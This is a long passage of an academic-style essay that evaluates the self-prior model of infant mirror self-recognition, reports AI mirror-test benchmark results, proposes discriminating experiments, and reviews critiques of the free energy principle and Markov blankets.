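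Kim and colleagues also want the self-prior to learn from the order of events, partly to explain how intentions develop. In their example, an infant first reaches for a bottle when it sees one, and later looks for a bottle because it is hungry. Order also matters for working out who caused a sensation, but while preferences change over weeks, a delay of half a second is enough to disrupt the sense of agency. To account for this sense of agency, the density would have to cover actions and the sensations that immediately follow them.

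Larger models, such as Transformers trained on data from all the senses over long periods, could learn finer regularities, perhaps including the small differences between twins. Kim and colleagues expect them to generalize from one shape of sticker to another, from touch to vision, and from objects on the body to objects elsewhere. Such generalization would make the agent more capable but further blur the boundary of its body. A large model might also learn that people stare at dirty faces, and prefer the reactions it usually gets. Its behavior would then look like embarrassment, but it could arise without representing what other people think.

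None of these extensions addresses feeling, and Kim and colleagues don't suggest that they would.

### The dark-room problem

Critics of the free energy principle have long asked why a creature that minimizes surprise doesn't find a dark, silent room and stay there. The self-prior makes the question more pressing, because an agent with one is designed to prefer familiar sensations.

Suppose that, while moving randomly, the agent in the five-position world had its hand at position 2 for 30% of the time and at each of the other positions for 17.5%. The surprisal is then −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20 nats per step at position 2 and 1.74 at any other position. If the agent kept moving randomly, its surprisal would average 1.58. Its best plan is therefore to keep its hand at position 2, even though it has never behaved that way. The self-prior scores each moment separately, so having the usual variety of sensations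 doesn't improve the agent's score.

If the agent keeps learning, the problem gets worse. After 10,000 more steps at position 2, the probability of that sensation rises from 0.3 to 0.65 and its surprisal falls to 0.43 nats. Sajid and colleagues' agents, which came to prefer grey walls and stayed beside them, seem to have fallen into this kind of loop.

The usual reply is that a dark room would surprise people because they don't expect darkness. This works well for fixed preferences, since no amount of time without food makes starvation attractive, but less well for learned ones. An infant used to light and noise would find the room strange at first, but after long enough it would become normal, like the sticker at position 3.

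Another reply is that the agent has bodily needs. In the runner example, a blood sugar shortfall of 2 mmol per liter added 8 nats of surprise, far more than the 0.54 nats the agent saves by staying at position 2. Hunger would make it leave the room, but after eating it would have no reason to stay out.

Defenders also point to expected information gain, which would make an agent leave position 2 as long as it expected to learn more than 0.54 nats somewhere else. But the expected gain shrinks as the agent learns, reaching zero in a room it knows completely, while its preference for the familiar remains. The remaining term in expected free energy favors varied actions, so it would make the agent move, but not toward any particular place.

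These replies show that an agent with all four terms needn't spend its life in the dark. How it would divide its time depends on the sizes of the terms and on how often the world disturbs it. We can't learn this from the reaching experiments, because they didn't include fixed preferences.

Infants prefer novelty to some extent. In Bahrick, Moss and Fadil's study, 3-month-olds looked longer at another infant's face than at their own. If the self-prior helps explain infant behavior, something else must often outweigh it.

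### Another way to pass

Vision-language models approach a mirror test very differently, because they learn about mirrors from images and text that people have produced. In Ziliotto and colleagues' benchmark, an agent has to find out its own color and go to the matching cube. The researchers prompt the model to identify its body color "using mirror evidence", so they supply the motive and also tell the model that the mirror is relevant.

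The benchmark does test whether a model can use a reflection for a further purpose, which the self-prior infant hasn't shown. Its control conditions also show that a good score can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the correct cube out of three in 90% of episodes with the mirror, but also in 52% without it, when chance was one in three. Over 21 episodes, a model that guessed would score at least 52% about 6% of the time, so luck could explain the score without the mirror, especially as this was the best of eight models.

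In another condition, the prompt began by telling the model that it was a robot of the wrong color. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw the mirror in every episode, but its success rate fell to 14%, well below chance, so it probably followed the false statement in most cases. GPT 5.1 did best, at 52%. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 71% of episodes when there were other robots in the room and 43% when it was alone, which shows how noisy these small samples are.

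*MirrorBench* is closer to the original mark test. A model sees a body, a mirror and a mark on the body, and has to steer a hand to the mark. The researchers gave 18 models progressively less help:

| What the prompt included | Highest success rate |
|---|---|
| The mirror, with step-by-step guidance on how to reason about it | 50% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| The mirror, without the guidance | 27% (GPT-4.1) |
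| No mention of the mirror | 0% |
| No mention of the mirror or of whose body had the mark | Close to 0% |

People with the same view and controls always reached the mark. Several models did worse than an agent that moved at random, because they kept steering the hand toward the reflected body instead of the real one. Both benchmarks used models well behind the best available in December 2026, so the scores may already be out of date. The method will stay useful for longer, because removing one hint at a time showed which parts of the solution the prompt had been supplying. The same approach would suit the self-prior infant, whose training may also have supplied parts of the solution.

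Reflections also cause errors in robots that have no mark to find. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, tested five robot-control systems on object-handling tasks with mirrors placed around them. Averaged over three mirror arrangements, the systems' success rates fell by between 11 and 57 percentage points. The robots often seemed to reach for reflected objects as if they were real. An agent needs to understand mirrors to locate a mark on its face, and a preference for familiar sensations doesn't provide that understanding.

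### Experiments that would tell the difference

To test whether a self-prior agent represents itself or only detects the unfamiliar, researchers first need to make its own face no more familiar than someone else's, for example by training the simulated infant with equal exposure to its own face and a companion's. They could then replace the mirror with a screen of the same size that always shows a face with a sticker on it, and vary whose face appears and whether it moves with the infant.

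| Face on the screen | If the infant only detects the unfamiliar | If it uses the match with its own movement |
|---|---|---|
| Its own, moving with it | Reaches for its own face | Reaches for its own face |
| Its own, in an old recording | Reaches for its own face | Doesn't reach |
| The companion's, moving with it | Reaches for its own face | Reaches for its own face |
| The companion's, moving independently | Reaches for its own face | Doesn't reach |

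The predictions for an infant that only detects the unfamiliar depend on the infant having learned at the mirror that reaching for its face makes stickers disappear. An infant that relied on appearance would show a third pattern, reaching for both versions of its own face and neither version of the companion's. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest a related experiment in which adults or other human participants see someone else's face in the mirror, with and without the illusion that it is their own. If the illusion makes people more likely to touch their own face when they see a mark, the mark's novelty can't fully explain why they do so.

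In another experiment, researchers could raise a simulated infant with a sticker always on its forehead, then remove the sticker. The self-prior predicts that the infant will try to put it back, or at least touch the place where it was. That result would confirm that the infant acts to restore what it is used to. To test whether it also represents the forehead as its own, researchers could seat it beside a companion that has also just lost a sticker and put the infant's sticker within reach. An infant that acted only to restore the usual view would be as likely to put the sticker on the companion's forehead as on its own.

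Hoffmann and colleagues also propose using distorting mirrors to test whether people guide their reach by the reflection, and comparing reaches for a seen mark with reaches for a vibrating target on the face. The vibrating target would also be useful for testing the mirror infant, once it had a sense of touch. If the infant could reach for a spot it felt but not for the same spot seen in the mirror, the problem would be in relating the reflection to its body.

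Liu and colleagues used non-reflective panels of the same shape as their mirrors to check whether the robots failed only because something was in the way. Between 50 and 88% of the failures specific to mirrors involved no recorded contact with the panel. A similar non-reflective panel would provide the chance rate that is missing for the simulated infant.

The hat and the low doorway would make the most demanding test. The infant would see in the mirror that it was wearing a tall hat it couldn't feel, and then have to crawl under a bar with the mirror out of sight. It should have encountered bars before, but never while wearing a hat, so that it couldn't have learned to duck by trial and error. For comparison, it would sometimes see the hat on its companion instead. If it lowered its head only after seeing the hat on itself, that would be evidence that it had learned something about its own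 body from the reflection. Restoring a familiar view couldn't explain the behavior, because at the bar there would be no unfamiliar view to correct.

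## How much of the explanation comes from the free energy principle

If the simulated infant did see a hat on its head in the mirror and later ducked under a bar, its success wouldn't necessarily be due to the free energy principle. The infant would rely on a probability density over familiar sensations, a model of how its body works and a planner, and an engineer could build all three without the principle. We can find out what the principle contributes to an account of the body or the self by restating the account without it and checking what is lost.

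| What the account explains | The account without the principle | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The rubber hand illusion | The brain judges whether sight and touch have one cause | Nothing that affects the fit to data |
| Why one's own touch feels weak | The brain lowers the precision of touch so that a predicted movement can begin | Nothing, because the claim is about reflexes and signals |
| The feeling of being a body | The brain forecasts the body's needs and acts early | Very little, since control theory also has forecasts and set points |
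| Self-awareness through planning | A planner needs a model of itself | The idea that everything that lasts is already partway to being a self |
| Mother and fetus as nested selves | Two bodies regulate each other | The boundaries, which the account draws with Markov blankets |

The accounts that would lose the least explanatory power without the free energy principle are mostly the ones researchers have tested the most. The last two would lose more because they depend on claims about everything that persists, or on Markov blankets.

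### A framework that no experiment could refute

*On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022, revised 2025) compares trying to falsify the principle with trying to falsify calculus. It argues that only specific models can fail, and that the choice of model does "most of the heavy lifting" when researchers study a real system. The forum post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* agrees that the principle is a tautology but treats this as a fault. It contrasts the principle with a hypothesis about how the thalamus and cortex work, which could be false.

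Even a specific model can be hard to refute if the modeler is free to choose the preferred prior. Suppose infants touch a sticker 80% of the time and ignore it otherwise. Leaving information gain aside, a model reproduces this if its preferred prior makes a touched sticker four times as probable as an ignored one. If the infants touched it only 20% of the time, the modeler could fit that too by changing the ratio to one quarter. The self-prior removes this freedom, because the infant's past sensations fix the ratio. In principle, someone who had recorded those sensations could predict before the experiment how often the infant would touch the sticker.

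Critics often object to the framework's generality. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports the complaint that active inference's predictions may differ too little from those of other theories to be falsifiable. *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* calls the principle unscientific and argues that active inference is ordinary feedback control under a new name. That verdict is too harsh for the specific models. For example, Brown and colleagues' model of why one's own touch feels weak makes predictions that could be wrong, and Job and Kilteni's results are hard to reconcile with it.

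### The case for having a framework

Defenders reply that a framework is useful if it connects problems and suggests models. De Vries points out that engineers usually build separate subsystems for perception, learning, planning and control, whereas active inference uses one objective for all four. A robot could pursue this objective through many small local calculations, which it could interrupt when time or battery power ran short. De Vries presents no benchmark comparisons with existing methods, so the argument gives a reason to try the approach but doesn't yet show that it works better.

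*A preposterous principle?* compares the free energy principle with evolution. It acknowledges that there isn't yet strong evidence that free energy minimization is ubiquitous, but says the idea is proving useful for explaining perception, illusions, movement and decisions. The principle does apply to a wide range of subjects, but natural selection also rules things out. A trait that evolved only to help another species would be a serious problem for natural selection, and it is hard to name an observation that would be a comparable problem for the free energy principle.

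Ramstead and colleagues make the stronger claim that a model built on the principle is the best one possible given what the modeler knows. They base this on a mathematical link between the principle and maximum entropy, a rule for spreading probability as evenly as the known facts allow. If we know only that a hand is in one of five positions, for example, the rule gives each position a probability of 0.2. If a model built on the principle fails, the mistake usually lies in the facts or assumptions that the modeler supplied. But then the modeler's choices should also get most of the credit when a model succeeds.

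### Taking the mathematics for the organism

The philosopher Mel Andrews accepts that the principle is empty but doesn't think this counts against it. *The math is not the territory* (Andrews, 2021) separates a model's mathematical structure from the interpretation a scientist gives it. For example, Alfred Lotka published equations in 1910 to describe chemical reactions. Vito Volterra used equivalent equations in 1926 to explain why predatory fish had multiplied in the Adriatic when fishing almost stopped during the First World War, but nobody could have learned anything about fish from the equations alone.

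Andrews argues that the free energy principle is a structure of this kind, and that researchers are wrong to treat parts of it as discoveries about nature. A modeler who uses the principle has already assumed that the system has a Markov blanket and a settled pattern of behavior. The conclusion that the system "has" a generative model follows from those assumptions, so it isn't new information about the organism. Likewise, if a modeler starts by drawing a blanket around an infant, the blanket can't be evidence that the infant is a self.

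Ramstead and colleagues reply that they don't confuse the two. They describe organisms as behaving *as if* they had a model of their surroundings, and they treat the scientist's model of the organism as separate. Friston, in *The Physics of 'As If'*, adds that such a description can be exact. An astronomer can treat the moon as a smooth sphere without losing accuracy at the scale of its orbit, and on this view the activity of large groups of neurons is exactly inference at a suitable scale. The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff, whose 2025 book prompted the exchange, disagrees. In *Response to Karl Friston*, he says the description of the moon's path is exact only in an imaginary vacuum. He compares the principle to Galileo's law that a ball rolling into a U-shaped cavity will rise to its starting height on the other side, which holds only without friction.

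Neither position is enough to establish a self. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) calls inference "a useful explanatory fiction" that the object may or may not entertain. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) also notes that the numbers can match without the system doing any Bayesian inference. In the first section's example, an agent that worked out the probability of a sticker after a touch reached a free energy of 1.97 nats. A lookup table with "0.32" written next to "touch" would reach the same value. Matching numbers therefore can't show that an infant represents itself.

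### The doctor's hammer

Markov blankets began as a tool for simplifying calculations. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) call this tool a "Pearl blanket", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced it. They call the newer idea, that a blanket is a real boundary between an organism and the world, a "Friston blanket". They argue that the success of Pearl blankets in statistics does not support Friston blankets.

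Their main example is the knee-jerk reflex. Neurons in the spinal cord make the leg kick if a doctor's hammer strikes the knee or if the brain sends a command. Suppose each happens one time in ten, independently, and that nothing else makes the neurons fire:

```
P(command | neurons fired)             = 0.1 / 0.19 ≈ 0.53
P(command | neurons fired, no hammer)  = 1
P(command | neurons fired, hammer)     = 0.1
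```

Even when an observer knows that the neurons fired, learning about the hammer changes the probability of a command. A blanket around the command therefore has to include the doctor's hammer, which makes the hammer part of the patient's boundary. If the knee tendon were added to the model between the hammer and the neurons, the tendon would replace the hammer on the blanket, and the boundary would move even though nothing about the patient had changed.

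In commentaries published with Bruineberg and colleagues' paper, Rainer Spiegel objects that a true knee-jerk reflex doesn't involve a command from the brain. Spiegel's model leaves out the command and keeps the hammer on the blanket as a sensory state. Spiegel finds nothing counterintuitive about that boundary, but adds that a more complete model of the reflex would produce counterintuitive ones. Mark Sprevak questions why anyone should expect a single correct boundary. Cells, people and nations can all count as agents, and their boundaries overlap. A modeler has to say which kind of agent they mean, just as someone calculating average coffee consumption has to decide what counts as a cup. The average can still be real after that choice.

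In his reply, Sprevak defends blankets well as real patterns but gives up on using them to discover the self. Someone asking whether a pregnant woman and her fetus are one self or two would have to decide what kind of self they meant before drawing the blanket. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, prefer to place blankets on a continuum between useful tools and real boundaries, which leaves the same decision to the modeler. *There is no "inference within a model"* concludes that neither kind of blanket can settle where the mind ends.

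Other critics have argued that some interesting systems have no blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies that, as the number of variables grows, essentially all systems have one, if we allow "soft" blankets that don't completely isolate the inside. This keeps the principle general, but it makes blankets useless for picking out selves, because a sandstorm would have one too. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) uses blankets to define types of object by how their boundaries behave over time. This may be a good way to find objects in data, but the definition depends on the environment and covers objects in general, not only those with a point of view.

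### Derivations that need special conditions

Researchers also disagree about whether the mathematics works for realistic systems. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) argues that additional assumptions are needed to conclude that a system with a Markov blanket performs inference. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) examines simple linear systems and finds an ambiguity in the derivation's description of how a system's most probable state moves.

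A small example shows why such conditions matter. Imagine an outside temperature, a sensor and an internal state. Each drifts back toward zero at the same rate and receives the same amount of random noise. The outside and the inside never affect each other directly, so the sensor looks like a blanket. If it is one, then the outside and the inside should be uncorrelated once we know the sensor's present reading:

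```
neighbors influence each other equally:         0
influence runs only from outside to inside:    −0.04
the same, with influence three times stronger: −0.36
```

The blanket fails in the one-way cases because the internal state lags behind the sensor. The internal state still reflects earlier readings, and the present outside temperature carries information about those readings. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) examines this problem in two standard models from physics. The problem is serious for an account of the self, because living things are out of equilibrium and their senses mostly carry influence inward. The assumption of a settled pattern also fits poorly with an infant, who roughly doubles in weight within about five months.

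Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, welcome the critique by Aguilera and colleagues but say it misinterprets how surprise and free energy are related. Some newer versions of the principle describe whole paths through time instead of momentary states. This works in the temperature example because the correlation disappears once we know the sensor's entire history. But the blanket is then a property of that history and no longer a surface around a body at a given moment.

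These objections don't refute the models. Alexander Tschantz, who co-wrote the critique of linear systems, also builds active inference models with Seth. A model of infant reaching can still be right if the derivation fails for most organisms, but the fact that infants exist would not show that they must work as the model describes.

### The self-prior without free energy

The self-prior makes a good test case because Kim and colleagues give the exact formula that their simpler agent uses to score an action:

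```
G = E[ H(o | s) ] + KL[ predicted observations ‖ self-prior ]
```

The first term measures how noisy the agent's senses are. The five-position world has no such noise, so only the surprise under the self-prior, −ln p̃(o), remains.

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which an agent learns or plans to collect as much reward as possible. Suppose a reinforcement learning agent has the same density and the same knowledge of its body as Kim and colleagues' agent. Its reward at each step is ln p̃(o), and it chooses among plans with the same softmax function. It then gives every plan exactly the same probability as their agent does. With the illustrative numbers from the reaching example, both agents favor going straight to the sticker over staying still by 40,000 to 1.

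A planner that always chose the best-scoring plan would also reach for the sticker. But a learner that only repeats previously rewarded actions wouldn't reach for it the first time, because the agent had never encountered a sticker. The agent therefore has to plan, but its planner doesn't have to be based on active inference.

Much of the continuous agent comes from reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues based much of their code on Dreamer, a reinforcement learning system that trains in imagined situations. They improve the agent's actions with a standard reinforcement learning method, using expected free energy in place of reward. The world model minimizes variational free energy, which Andrews notes is equivalent to an objective that machine learning researchers already use. Kim and colleagues say that the self-prior closely resembles "distributional familiarity motivation", a category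 that Oudeyer and Kaplan had already described.

Active inference adds a reason to combine familiarity, bodily needs and curiosity in one score. The simpler experiment couldn't show whether this helps, because the agent had no bodily needs and nothing left to learn. The continuous agent had to learn how its body works, so curiosity may have helped there. Training it again without the information term would show how much curiosity helped.

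### The same behavior under rival theories

In a causal inference account, the infant infers where the sticker's touch comes from. If the infant feels a touch on the left arm while the right hand is elsewhere, something else must be touching the arm. This inference comes closer to telling self from non-self than the self-prior does, but it gives the infant no reason to act. A modeler would have to add one, such as a dislike of foreign objects on the skin.

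Other theories do not use probabilities. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* (Mangalam, 2025) argues that Bayesian models can fit almost any pattern of data and discusses alternatives from ecological psychology and the study of dynamic systems. Sensorimotor contingency theory, which the psychologist J. Kevin O'Regan helped develop, explains perception through people's knowledge of how their movements change their sensations. *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (Spisak, Popescu and colleagues, including O'Regan, 2025) applies this idea to a classic experiment in which researchers tie a hanging mobile to one of an infant's limbs and the infant starts to move that limb more than the others.

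Their simulated infant did the same. They removed parts of the model one at a time and found that it needed to predict the results of its actions, explore, and have noisy movements and realistic motor control. The simulated infant sometimes moved in a burst after the mobile was disconnected, as real infants occasionally do.

| Theory | A new sticker, with nothing left to learn | A sticker worn for weeks | A mobile tied to one foot |
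|---|---|---|---|
| Self-prior alone, or a familiarity reward with a planner | Reaches and stays | Shows little interest | Keeps the foot still at first |
| Novelty reward | Keeps the hand off | Shows little preference | Kicks until the novelty fades |
| Causal inference plus a dislike of foreign objects | Reaches | Still reaches | No clear prediction |
| Sensorimotor contingency | Explores, with no reason to stay | Explores, with no reason to stay | Kicks with the tied foot |

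The predictions for sensorimotor contingency and the sticker are extrapolations, because Spisak and colleagues modeled only the mobile. In the five-position world, a hand on the sticker produces the same single touch as the sticker alone. An agent that wanted its movements to change what it feels would do better to move its hand over the bare part of the arm.

The self-prior alone doesn't explain why infants kick more when kicking moves a mobile. The mobile's movement is unfamiliar at first, so an infant guided only by the self-prior should avoid kicking. The self-prior might still explain the burst of kicking after the mobile is disconnected, if the infant had become used to the movement and was trying to bring it back. Active inference can explain the early kicking by adding expected information gain, but a reinforcement learning agent with a curiosity bonus can explain it too.

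### A result that would favor active inference

Active inference fixes the weight of information relative to familiarity, whereas in reinforcement learning the modeler can give curiosity any weight. In active inference, one nat of information makes up for one nat of unfamiliarity. This ratio is hard to test when the modeler chooses fixed preferences, because they can be chosen to fit the data. With a self-prior, researchers could measure what is familiar and then check the ratio.

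Suppose an infant has felt one texture in 20% of past touches and two others in 15% each. The infant can now reach into one of three pockets. Pocket A always holds the more common texture. Pocket B holds one of the other two for the whole session, so a single touch reveals which one. Pocket C switches between the same two at random, so one touch doesn't help the infant predict the next.

| Pocket | Surprise (nats) | Information gained (nats) | G |
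|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |
| B | 1.90 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| C | 1.90 | 0 | 1.90 |

On the first choice, active inference predicts that infants will favor B, then A, then C, in the proportions 46%, 31% and 23%. An infant who sought only familiarity would favor A and treat B and C alike. One who sought only novelty would also treat B and C alike, but prefer both to A.

Researchers could then make the textures in B rarer until infants chose A and B equally often. Active inference predicts that this will happen when each texture in B is half as common as the one in A. If curiosity counted for twice as much, it would happen when each was a quarter as common. Finding the same exchange rate of 1 across different ages, senses and tasks would favor active inference over its rivals, which give no reason to expect that value. This result still wouldn't be evidence for the free energy principle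 itself, because Kenny derived a closely related rule for choosing actions without using the principle.
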